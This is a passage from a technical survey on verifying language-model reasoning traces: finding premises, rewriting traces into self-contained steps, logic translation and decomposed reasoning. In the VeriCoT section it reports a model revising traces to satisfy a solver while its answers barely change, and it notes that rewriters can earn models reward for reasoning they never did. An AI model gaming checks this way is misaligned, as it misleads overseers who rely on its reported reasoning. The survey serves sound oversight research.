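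The seven models that acted as checkers labelled each step as correct, a native error or an accumulation error. In the full-context check, the model saw the question and all earlier steps and chose a label directly. In the premises-only check, the model found the premises first and then followed the procedure above. Some of the results are:

| Checker and chains | Full context | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
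| GPT-4o, GSM8K, all chains | 68.5% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K, wrong answers: correct steps | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K, wrong answers: native errors | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K, wrong answers: accumulation errors | 13.2% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o, MATH, chains with wrong answers | 50.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, MATH, chains with correct answers | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH, all chains | 60.2% | 54.9% |
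| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH, chains with correct answers | 90.6% | 51.0% |

Average accuracy rose in all 28 combinations of checker and dataset except Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. Accuracy on chains with correct answers fell in all of them except GPT-4o on GSM8K, and the drops were generally smaller for larger models.

The premises-only check therefore improves accuracy only if enough of the solutions are wrong. On MATH, it raised GPT-4o's score by about 19 points on solutions with wrong answers and lowered it by about 7 on those with correct answers. On those figures, the full-context check would be more accurate overall if more than about three-quarters of the solutions were right. Someone who mainly wants to catch mistakes might still prefer the premises-only check.

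The gain on accumulation errors is the largest, but probably the least informative about premises. The full-context checker had to recognise inherited errors itself, whereas a program labelled them in the premises-only method. The full-context prompt also included instructions to focus only on "whether the current step is valid" and to "Mark a statement as CORRECT unless you find a specific error." A model that followed those instructions would approve "So 43" and miss the accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the low scores to a general bias towards marking steps as correct. Ling's results suggest such a bias exists, but the prompt may well have added to it. A fairer test would have used the same three stages for both checks and varied only what the model saw, as Ling's second experiment did.

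On these short chains, noticing the original mistake seems to have been harder than finding the premises. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the premises that o1-preview had identified, its accuracy on GSM8K was 78.7%, slightly lower than with the premises it had identified itself. GPT-4o missed nearly half of the native errors in GSM8K chains with wrong answers, and if the checker misses the error in step 2, nothing marks steps 3 to 5 as suspect. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that finding the earliest error remains difficult even for strong checkers.

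False alarms spread in the same way, which probably explains some of the losses on correct chains. If the checker wrongly rejects an early step, the program relabels every step that depends on it. An extra premise can do harm for the same reason. If a model lists a wrong line as a premise of a step that doesn't use it, the step could still pass its own check, but the program would label it an accumulation error.

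One formula in the paper doesn't fit the rest of the method. It gives the probability of a chain as

$$\mathbb{P}(s_1 \mid q) \times \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathbb{P}(s_{i+1} \mid q, s_i)$$

where $q$ is the question and $t$ is the number of steps. Each step here depends only on the question and the step immediately before it, which isn't how models write. If the formula were right, "So 41" could not draw on the 6, which is three lines up and doesn't appear in step 4. The experiments don't rely on the formula, because both methods give the model every earlier step, so this doesn't affect the results.

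A bigger limitation is that Llama 3.1 8B isn't a reasoning model. Its chains were short and rarely had the false starts and reversals that are common in long traces, so the positive results are for fairly tidy text.

### Premises in long traces

*When the Chain Breaks* applies the aggregative method to longer reasoning. It split 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with labelled errors, into 2,030 sentences, of which only 1,171 made a checkable claim. GPT-5 identified the premises of each of those sentences, a logic solver tested whether the sentence followed from them, and a web search looked for evidence for or against factual claims. People had marked the errors by hand, including those corrected later in the trace.

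The system found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. A plain yes-or-no prompt to GPT-5 found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. The plain prompt had the higher F1, 0.47 against 0.39. This isn't a direct test of premises against full context, because the system also relied on the solver and the search engine. The solver reportedly rejects a step for any small logical leap or unstated assumption, and long traces contain many of both.

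Inherited labels also caused 44% of the false alarms, where the system flagged a sentence only because it depended on something the system had already rejected. In one trace, the system rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), because its search had found a similar but different claim that it mistook for a refutation. It then flagged 18 sentences in a row.

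The graph does make such mistakes easier to clear up. A person who sees 18 flags leading back to one sentence can check that sentence and dismiss them all. The system was designed for this kind of use, and to catch more errors even if that meant more false alarms. The 16 people who tried it rated it 6.25 out of 7 for finding the wrong steps, although some found the graph hard to read when it had many links.

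It is still unclear how well models can find premises in a long trace. The choice of the aggregative method was based on Mukherjee's result of 90% recall, but that came from chains of about seven steps. The system's evaluation measured how many errors it found, not how many premises GPT-5 missed. Long traces also pose problems that short chains don't. If the model recounts the multiples of 15 and finds 90 after all, later steps rest on the new count, and the premise-finder has to recognise that the old one no longer applies. *LCoT-GV* (2026), which builds graphs from long traces to judge their steps, reports that reasoning models sometimes repeat the same step hundreds or thousands of times, so the premise-finder may have to choose among many copies of a premise.

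Finding premises also requires reading everything that came before, since a premise could be anywhere. Mukherjee's aggregative method gives the model all the earlier steps for each new one, which uses extra tokens. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which extracts graphs of claims from traces about puzzles, similarly uses the trace up to each claim and all the claims already extracted. *LCoT-GV* instead narrows the search to a pool of candidate steps and compares each with the new step, using only the last five steps on the candidate's branch as context, but it would miss a premise outside the pool.

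The check itself may be local, then, but someone has to see the whole trace to choose the premises, and the checker has to trust that choice. A premise set contains the lines that support a step, so it can omit a line that conflicts with the step. Suppose a proof assumes early on that n is even, and much later draws a conclusion from "n = 7". The conclusion may follow from n = 7, and a checker who saw only that premise would approve it.

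If the model named its premises as it wrote, there would be no need to search for them afterwards. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a formal notation in which each step lists the initial facts, assumptions or earlier claims it relies on. *LogicTrack* also makes the model list what each step relies on, and lets a step use an earlier conclusion only if that conclusion has passed the logic solver. A mistake can then spread only if the solver accepts it, or if it lies in the background knowledge that a step adds or in the translation into logic. Both methods depend on the model citing the right premises, which GPT-3.5-turbo failed to do even in a two-line problem about rainfall. They also don't help with traces already written in ordinary prose, which cite no premises and contain lines like "take it off again".

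## Rewriting a finished trace so that its parts can be checked separately

Ordinary traces don't cite their premises, so anyone who wants separate checkers to judge the parts has to rewrite the trace first. Each rewritten step has to include the question it helps answer, any earlier results and background knowledge it relies on, and a complete claim, because its checker will see nothing else. The rewriter also has to remove references to other lines and any abandoned attempts that the argument doesn't need.

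### Six operations on the counting example

The work divides into six operations:

1. Replace references with what they refer to. "Both" becomes "divisible by both 3 and 5".
2. State the claim as a full sentence.
3. State the premises, meaning the earlier results and the parts of the question that the claim relies on.
4. State the question that the step serves.
5. Supply missing background knowledge.
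6. Remove abandoned attempts that nothing rests on, but keep any that rule out a case.

The order of these edits matters. A rewriter has to work out what there are 41 of before looking for the premises of "So 41", and has to find those premises before identifying the background missing between them and the claim. Removing unused lines comes last because a rewriter can only tell that a line is unused after finding the premises of every other step.

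The first five operations turn the counting example into this:

| Step | Question | Given | Background | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3, and how many by 5? | Nothing | Every third integer is divisible by 3, and every fifth by 5 | 33 are divisible by 3 and 20 by 5 |
| 2 | How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by both 3 and 5? | Nothing | Integers divisible by both are exactly the multiples of 15 | 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 are, and no others, so there are 6 |
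| 3 | How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 or both? | 33 are divisible by 3, 20 by 5, and 6 by both | Adding 33 and 20 counts the integers divisible by both twice | 47 are, because 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 |
| 4 | Is 47 the number of integers from 1 to 100 divisible by 3 or 5 but not both? | 47 are divisible by 3 or 5 or both | 15 is divisible by both | No, because the 47 include integers divisible by both |
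| 5 | How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both? | 47 are divisible by 3 or 5 or both, and 6 by both | The 47 include the 6 | 41 are, because 47 − 6 = 41 |

Someone who sees only one of these rows can check it. A checker with only row 3 can confirm that 47 follows from the given numbers without knowing whether 33 is right, because whoever has row 1 checks that. If the model had overlooked 90, the checker with row 2 could find the gap, because that row includes the range and the words "and no others".

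The sixth operation then removes row 4. The row's claim is true, but no other row depends on it, and the subtraction in row 5 already covers the instruction "take it off again". The model also abandoned 47 as its answer, but row 3 has to stay because row 5 uses that number.

Whether to keep an abandoned attempt depends on what the answer has to establish. In the puzzle about the house number, a model might first find house 35 on a street of 49, reject it because the street must have at least 50 houses, and then find house 204 on a street of 288. It might also try the next solution, house 1,189 on a street of 1,681, and reject it because the street is too long. The rewritten trace can leave out both failures if the task is only to find a house that works, but it should keep them if the answer includes the claim that 204 is the only solution, because they rule out the solutions on either side.

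The rewritten steps are about 200 words long, compared with 30 for the originals. A rewriter would have to merge many of the steps in a trace of several hundred. Most existing methods do only some of the six operations.

### Making a claim stand alone

The editing that Choi and colleagues studied on Wikipedia covers the first operation and part of the second. Their annotators took about four minutes per sentence, and in a pilot they needed the whole article for 10–20% of the sentences. Two of the researchers judged a sample of rewrites and found 67.5% of the best model's sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the annotators'. The model usually erred by omitting a necessary edit and rarely made up facts.

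Some of the sentences that annotators couldn't repair look a lot like lines from a trace. One, from an article on temperature, begins "The metals' ratios are even greater". The sentence before it compares the heat needed to melt ice with the heat needed to warm the same mass of water by one degree. An editor would have to restate that whole comparison, not just swap a few words, to make the sentence about metals stand alone.

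Choi's definition also preserves only the conditions under which a sentence is true, not what it implies. If somebody asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that its best result was reaching the 2018 final implies "no". The decontextualised sentence keeps the fact about the final but can lose the "no". Rewriting a trace step can similarly lose much of what the step does in its place, such as answering an earlier doubt or replacing a number. Stating the step's question and premises restores some of this.

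Later systems prompt a general language model instead of training a special one. In the 2025 prompts from *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, the model receives a sentence, its ambiguous fragments and the relevant fragments of context, and has to rewrite the sentence while staying as close as possible to the original. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model reply "Cannot be decontextualized" and stop. A model that rewrites traces needs that option too, because if it has to rewrite "take it off again", it will pick a meaning for "it" whether or not the trace makes the meaning clear.

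It is harder to decide how much context to add. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the example of a claim about Ann Jansson, a name shared by more than one person. Given only the name, a checker may find evidence about the wrong woman. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" solves this problem, but adding her date of birth and her club makes the claim harder to verify, because the evidence must then confirm those details as well. Gunjal and Durrett therefore ask that a rewritten claim mean the same thing alone as it did in its original place and that, among the rewrites that achieve this, it be the one that the largest number of possible documents would support.

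They used 812 claims from ChatGPT answers to test the effect of adding too much detail. A model rewrote the claims, and another prompt produced evidence that supported the original claim but not one of the added details. An unnecessary detail turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 9.6% of the dataset with a loosely worded rewriting prompt, and in 1.7% with a stricter one. Adding too little detail also causes errors. On 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else, an automatic checker reached the right verdict from the right person's article 68.7% of the time without rewriting, and 73.4% to 76.2% of the time with it. The loose prompt, which added the most words, scored highest.

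Adding too much context to a step of a trace would cause false alarms. Suppose a rewriter expands "So 41" to "Since 33 are divisible by 3, 20 by 5 and 6 by both, 41 are divisible by exactly one of them", and the 33 is wrong. A checker would reject the whole sentence, although the model made its mistake in step 1. Keeping earlier results in a separate "Given" column avoids this, because the checker takes them as true and checks only the new step.

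*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) also separates a claim from its conditions. For the claim that France, as of 2026 and excluding its overseas departments, has a population of 64.5 million, it stores the population as a core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. A checker can then mark the year as wrong without rejecting the population figure. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, and its average error was 4–10% lower than that of a method that keeps all the conditions in one sentence. A simpler system without qualifiers correlated with the human scores about as well, so the improvement was modest. Qualifiers differ from premises because the checker still has to verify the year, whereas a checker of row 5 takes the 47 for granted.

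*The Warrant Gap* (2026) breaks a claim into typed pieces and, without rewriting them, looks for evidence on each. It then scores that evidence again with the full claim as context. This may be a sensible way to check facts, but it restores the context by no longer checking the pieces separately.

All of these methods deal with claims of fact, and none of them writes down what an inference such as "So 41" rests on.

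### Summarising before checking

Methods that summarise a trace and then check the summary come closer to the full set of operations. *OPV* (Outcome-based Process Verifier; Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, turn the trace into a solution of about 5 to 15 steps. The summary should keep every calculation, list and case analysis, and leave out trial and error, recalculations and assumptions that were later overturned. A second model, the verifier, reads the problem and the summary and returns the position of the first wrong step with an explanation, or −1 if it finds none.

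Wu's team trained the verifier on more than 40,000 expert-annotated solutions and tested it on another 2,202, which averaged about seven steps. The verifier had to decide, without a reference answer, whether each solution contained any error. Its F1 was 83.1, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. Every model in this test read the same summaries, so the result is evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show whether a summary is easier to check than the original trace.

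The steps of such a summary also depend on one another. Wu's prompt includes an instruction to define each symbol where it first appears, so a checker who received only step 7 might not know what its letters mean. This doesn't matter for Wu's purposes because the verifier sees the whole summary and is instructed to evaluate the entire solution.

*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which one model directs several others to attempt a problem, compare attempts and test a proposed answer. The system includes a summariser that turns a full derivation into a numbered chain of steps. The summariser's instructions match several of the six operations. Each step should be one inference, with its concrete result and the calculation, theorem or case analysis that produces it. The summariser should leave out the search, keeping an abandoned route only when ruling it out is part of the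 argument. It must label anything the derivation states without support "(asserted)" instead of filling the gap.

Under the prompt, each step "must stand alone", meaning that a reader who sees only the steps "can retrace and check the whole argument". The steps therefore don't depend on the original trace, but they can depend on each other. For example, "47 − 6 = 41" would satisfy the instruction if an earlier step explained the 47 and the 6. Before sending the steps to separate checkers, somebody would still have to add the premises and question to each one.

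The system improved accuracy on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. Compared with a single attempt by the same model, it raised Gemma 4 31B from 42.7% to 60.7%, GPT-OSS-120B from 45.3% to 50.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 62.0% to 75.3%. We can learn little from these gains about the summaries, because Meng and Zhang removed three other parts of the system in turn but always kept the summariser. They needed it because several full derivations wouldn't fit in the next model's context. The model that tries to refute a proposed answer is given only the problem and the answer, not the steps.

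### Translating steps into logic

*VeriCoT* tests whether each step follows from its premises and, when it doesn't, proposes the missing background as an added premise. A language model translates each step into a formula, and a logic solver checks the formula against everything established so far. A step that contradicts earlier statements counts as an error, and one that doesn't follow even with added premises counts as ungrounded.

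In the paper's example, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The first step of the trace is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the second is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't derive an age from a birth year, so the language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The second step then follows.

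The solver contributed much less to the first step. The language model found a premise in the question that was identical to the step, so the solver confirmed only that a statement follows from itself. This is reasonable for a step that repeats a given fact, as long as someone checks that the question contains it. But if a premise can simply copy the step, the solver will accept any claim that doesn't contradict earlier statements. Another language model prevents this by judging whether each premise is acceptable, though the algorithm treats that check as optional.

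The researchers ran the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions:

| | Rule puzzles | Biomedical questions | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Traces that passed when the model could not add premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Correct answers among traces that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

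Almost no trace passed without added premises. Even with those premises, about 85% of the tax-law traces failed, though 80% of the answers were right. A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on the rule puzzles but only slight evidence on the biomedical questions.

A formula can also differ from the sentence it came from. For example, the paper wrongly claims that the solver would find a contradiction with the premise about age if the second step had been that Charlie is at most 15. The formula for that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with being at most 15. A reader of the sentence knows that someone born in 2005 must have been 17 or 18 in 2023, but the formula leaves out the lower limit, which the researchers evidently read into it. The method would probably still reject the step as ungrounded.

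Proof sketches take translation further. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical proofs, and a small program checks every inference. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the placeholder "sorry", and Lean will check everything else. A sketch consists of intermediate statements with gaps where their proofs should be. In simplified notation, where #( ) counts the integers from 1 to 100 that fit a description, the counting example becomes:

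```
theorem:  #(3 or 5, but not both) = 41
  a:  #(3) = 33              gap
  b:  #(5) = 20              gap
  c:  #(3 and 5) = 6         gap
  d:  #(3 or 5) = 47         gap, may use a, b and c
  the theorem, from c and d  gap
```

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving system from 2025, works this way. A general model writes the sketch, a smaller one tries to fill each gap as a separate problem that can include the earlier statements as premises, and a program joins the results into one proof. Each gap is very close to a node, because it has a stated question and listed premises, the worker needs no other context, and the answer can be checked mechanically. If the trace had claimed 34 multiples of 3 and 19 of 5, nobody could fill gaps a and b, although the answer would still be 41.

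Filling a gap, like solving any step afresh, doesn't show that the model's own reasoning was sound. A prover could establish line d by testing all 100 integers, without using a, b or c.

Lean also can't check whether the theorem matches the question. In logic, "or" includes the case where both are true, so a translator who overlooked "but not both" would ask for a proof that #(3 or 5) = 47. Lean could accept such a proof even though 47 is the wrong answer to the question.

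### Whether the rewrite still represents the original

Even in the counting example, the rewriter had to make up part of the argument, because the trace never contains 33 + 20 − 6. Row 3 includes it because it is the obvious way to get 47 from the numbers in steps 1 and 2, and because "again" in step 4 suggests an earlier subtraction. The model probably got 47 this way, but a checker who approves row 3 is approving a calculation that the rewriter supplied.

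Rewriting can damage a sound argument. Wu's team first tried the summaries that reasoning models write after their thinking, but these left out crucial steps, and changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. To save money, the team still used such summaries when they later ran their verifier on 674,000 solutions in a public training dataset, and it flagged 53,700. Experts looked at 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed with the verifier on 44. Two of the other six were correct solutions whose summaries had introduced logical gaps.

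A rewriter can also repair an unsound argument, which is harder to notice. Suppose the model had listed only 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 in step 2 but still written "so 6". A rewriter who knows that the answer is 6 may add 90 without thinking about it, and every row would pass. Wu's summarising prompt makes this more likely. It calls the trace a "standard solution", which suggests that it is correct, and requires a version that has no logical gaps but adds nothing to the original. If the original has a gap, the model can't meet both requirements. Meng and Zhang's "(asserted)" label is better because it lets the summariser mark a gap instead of filling it.

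It is unclear how often repairs happen. Wu's experts looked at solutions the verifier had flagged, but a repaired solution would usually pass. To find repairs, someone would have to compare solutions that passed with the traces they came from.

Whether a repair matters depends on why someone is checking the trace. An engineer deciding whether to trust the answer 41 may accept a repaired argument, since a sound argument for 41 is a reason to believe it whoever wrote it. The repair matters a lot if a developer uses the verdicts to reward or penalise the model's steps, because the model would get credit for reasoning it didn't do. It also matters a lot to an overseer who wants to know how the model reached its answer.

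The revision experiments in *VeriCoT* suggest that the verdict on a rewritten trace can be a poor measure of the original's quality. When a trace failed, the researchers showed the model the errors and had it write another version. The share of traces that passed rose by 8 to 15 points on the three sets of questions, but the share of correct answers moved by less than 2 points and fell slightly on the rule puzzles. The model had used the feedback to write traces that the solver would accept, while its conclusions barely changed.

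Removing abandoned attempts can hide a flaw even when everything that remains is accurate. Imagine that after "So 41" the model lists the integers one by one, counts 40, writes "hmm, probably miscounted", and gives 41 as its answer. No later step uses the count of 40, so the sixth operation as stated would remove it, even though it is the only evidence in the trace that something might be wrong. *The Warrant Gap* uses the label "undercutter" for a similar problem in fact-checking, where evidence supports a claim on its own but stops supporting it once the reader knows about a missing condition or an omitted contrary finding. A rewriter should therefore also keep any abandoned line that conflicts with something in the final argument, unless the trace shows what was wrong with that line.

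Researchers have developed measures of rewrite quality, though for factual claims rather than reasoning traces. According to Liu and colleagues, one is the share of rewritten claims that the original text supports. Another measures whether the original implies each rewritten claim, whether each claim stands alone, and whether the claims together cover the original. On a trace, the support test should catch repairs, such as a 90 that the model never wrote, and the coverage test should catch omissions, such as the count of 40.

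Legitimate background would also fail the test of support, because no line of the trace mentions that adding 33 and 20 counts some integers twice. The simplest solution is to mark whatever the rewriter adds. In the rewritten example, everything in the "Background" column comes from the rewriter, and a checker can judge it as a separate claim. The 33 + 20 − 6 in row 3 should also be marked. If each row also listed the lines it came from, a person could compare the row with those lines in a few seconds.

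Coverage takes more work to check, because only someone who reads the whole trace can tell what the rewriter left out. Rewriting therefore doesn't remove the need for such a reader, but it may make their job easier. Looking for a missing line requires less mathematics than judging a proof, although it could take just as long on a trace of several hundred steps.

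## Having models reason in separate parts from the start

A rewriter can change an argument or drop something that mattered. Neither could happen if the model reasoned in separate parts from the start. The model would also have little context for each part, as at a node, so a checker could work from the same text the model had. Researchers have tried versions of this, from sub-questions answered in isolation to models that keep one main line of reasoning and delegate pieces of it. These methods risk losing accuracy.

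### Answering each sub-question in a fresh context

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary chain of thought with decomposition in one context and in separate contexts. One of the paper's questions is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, the copy of the model that answers "When was the band Paramore formed?" isn't given the original question.

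Factored decomposition works like this:

1. The model reads the question and lists sub-questions. Some of them may refer to the answers to others.
2. Fresh copies of the model answer the sub-questions that don't refer to any others. Each copy sees one sub-question.
3. The model reads the answers and updates its list, replacing references with the answers they refer to. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until it signals that it has enough.
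4. The model reads the original question with all the sub-questions and answers, and chooses a final answer.

The model was an assistant built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and it long predates reasoning models. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

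| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
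| Points lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing the reasoning as questions barely lowered accuracy, but answering those questions in separate contexts lowered it by nearly four points. Factored decomposition was still more accurate than showing the model examples and having it answer without written reasoning (79.7%).

The last three rows measure faithfulness, meaning whether the model reached its answer through the written reasoning. In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. In the corruption test, they inserted a mistake into one step and had the model continue from there. In the bias test, they added a sentence in which the user guesses a wrong answer. Factored decomposition did best on all three. In a second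 bias test, the correct answer to every example was "A", which made little difference to any method that used reasoning.

The bias result is the easiest to explain, because a worker that sees only "When was the band Paramore formed?" can't be influenced by a hint it never reads. Subtracting the losses from the average accuracies gives about 73% accuracy for factored decomposition after a misleading hint, compared with about 65% for ordinary chain of thought. So hiding the context improves accuracy when the context is misleading, but reduces it when the context is useful.

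The corruption result is more ambiguous. A model that notices and corrects the inserted mistake keeps its original answer, so it counts as less faithful. Factored decomposition may have changed its answer more often partly because its workers had less text from which to notice the mistake.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues had refined the examples in their prompt partly to keep sub-questions self-contained, but the model still sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context. When it got no answer, it sometimes repeated the question instead of fixing it.

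### What gets lost between the parts

Factored decomposition differs from ordinary chain of thought in both its procedure and what each worker sees, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference lowers accuracy. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied only what each worker sees. They built pipelines of three or four stages, each a separate call to the same model. In the strict version, each stage after the first sees only what the previous stage wrote. The full version uses the same instructions, but every stage also sees the original problem. They ran 21 open models on 200 problems from each of two maths benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500.

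In the worst case, the 12-billion-parameter model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the MATH-500 problems in the strict version, 55.5% in the full version and 79.5% in a single call. Reasoning models lose accuracy too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B went from 81.5% in a single call to 55.5% in the strict version, and letting each stage see the problem brought it back to 78.0%. Accuracy didn't recover at all when Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all of the problem's words with blanks and kept the layout, so the extra length of the prompts doesn't explain the recovery.

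The instructions for what to pass on made a large difference. One pipeline had a stage that listed "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". In the rainfall problem that GPT-3.5-turbo miscited, 0.35 inches less rain fell in April than in March. A stage following this instruction could write "0.81 inches, 0.35 inches, rainfall in April" and omit "less than in March", which no later stage could recover. When the researchers also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the gap between the strict and full versions shrank on MATH-500 for all nine models they tried. For gemma-3-12B, it fell from 36.5 points to 7.0.

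It also matters which stage sees the problem again. When a single interface lost information, showing the problem to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before on all seven models. On MATH-500, showing it to the stage before was worse than not showing it again at all. Showing half of the problem recovered almost nothing.

These pipelines are more restrictive than factored decomposition, because even the stage that writes the final answer can't see the question. The strict results therefore probably overstate how much a tree of sub-questions would lose. They still show that separation can lose a lot even when every stage does its job, if no earlier stage was asked for a detail that a later one needs.

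### One move per worker

Some tasks have a short, complete description. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models working alone were reliable up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero.

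Meyerson's team gave each move to a separate worker. The worker's prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The worker returns the next move and the position it leads to, and only these pass to the next worker. For each move, the system keeps asking new workers until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the probability that all $s$ moves are right is at least roughly

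$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

The formula pessimistically assumes that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Suppose a worker gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, the system would complete the 10-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time and the 20-disk puzzle practically never. With a lead of three votes, it would complete the 20-disk puzzle about 99.9% of the time.

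The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens, because workers whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to produce such answers. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One move took 18 rounds of voting, so some positions were much harder than others and errors weren't fully independent.

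Voting works here because all the workers get the same stated question, and their answers either match or don't. This isn't true of sentences that a model rewrites in the middle of an ordinary trace. Anyone can also check a single move using only the worker's prompt, so these moves are the clearest examples of self-contained subtasks that a language model has produced on this scale.

However, the researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt. They distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and tested only execution. The strategy wasn't hard to find, since models often suggested it themselves. A bigger advantage was that a model needs only the strategy, the position and the previous move to choose the next move, regardless of how the disks got there. Most hard problems can't be summarized this way at each step. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some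 important problems can't be divided this finely. They report promising early experiments in which models also choose how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, but that task still has a known method.

### Keeping only a short state

If a problem has no ready-made description of where things stand, a model might learn to write one. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a model to reason in chunks and forget all but the recent text. The model first writes up to 8,000 tokens. The system then deletes the context and starts a new one with the prompt

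$$x_l = q \oplus y_{l-1}[-m:]$$

where $x_l$ is the prompt for chunk $l$, $q$ is the question, $\oplus$ means "followed by", and $y_{l-1}[-m:]$ is the last $m$ tokens that the model wrote in the previous chunk. In the main experiment $m$ was 4,000. The question also includes the first 100 tokens of the trace, in case they contain a plan. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens and the system resets again, up to a total of 24,000.

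There is no separate summary. With these settings, the carried-over state from the second chunk on is everything the model wrote in that chunk. A result stays visible for one more chunk and then disappears, unless the model writes it down again. *InftyThink+* (2026), which describes a related method, says that the resets preserve essential state information, but the system keeps the last 4,000 tokens whatever they contain, so training has to teach the model to put the essentials there.

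Aghajohari's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to reason in chunks, using reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They trained another copy to write a single trace of up to 24,000 tokens. The two were equally accurate before training. Afterwards, the chunked model scored higher on three sets of competition problems and matched or slightly beat the single-trace model on science and programming questions. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, while the single-trace model levelled off at about the length it had trained on.

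Splitting a trace into chunks reduces computation because each new token takes more computation when more text is in view. Doubling the length of a long trace roughly quadruples the total computation with one growing context, but only doubles it with chunks of fixed size. The researchers estimate that training on traces averaging about 95,000 tokens would take 27 months with one growing context and 7 months with chunks on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

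An outsider can find the premises of a chunk much more easily than those of a segment of an ordinary trace. The question, the carried-over text and the chunk are all the written text that the model had, so the outsider doesn't need to search hundreds of earlier steps. But the carried-over text may contain results whose reasons were dropped several chunks ago. The outsider would have to accept those results as given, and someone else would have to check the chunks that produced them.

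A chunk also ends when the tokens run out, which may be in the middle of a case or a calculation. At 28 tokens per step, the average that Belkhiter's team found on AIME problems, 4,000 tokens would contain about 140 steps, and none of them would cite its premises. Suppose a reset in the counting example kept only "But that isn't what's asked, take it off again." Given the question, the model could count everything afresh and still reach 41. An outsider couldn't tell whether the new calculation was what that line had meant. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the state has to be good enough for the same model to continue, whether or not a reader can follow it. (Whether other models can continue from the same text is a separate matter.)

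Summaries might suit a reader better. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the model writes a trace, summarises it and continues from the summary alone. But the list of results a checker might want isn't always enough for the model. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes tests in which a program kept a list of the latest answers to each problem in a long synthetic task. In one run the list covered all 64 problems, with 34 correct answers, but the model still started again at Problem 1, solved every problem a second time and broke down as it had before. After the researchers trained a model to write its own summaries, the summaries also recorded which problems were finished.

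### Delegating to fresh contexts

Separation is looser when one copy of the model, the main agent, keeps its own line of reasoning and decides when to hand out work. The other copies, often called subagents, each start with only a written brief. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the brief describes the subtask and includes whatever context the main agent thinks is relevant, and the subagent sends back a report. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that this keeps each context shorter but requires the main agent to repeat information that a single trace would already contain. The brief is similar to a node's question, except that the copy writing it may have a long and messy trace of its own.

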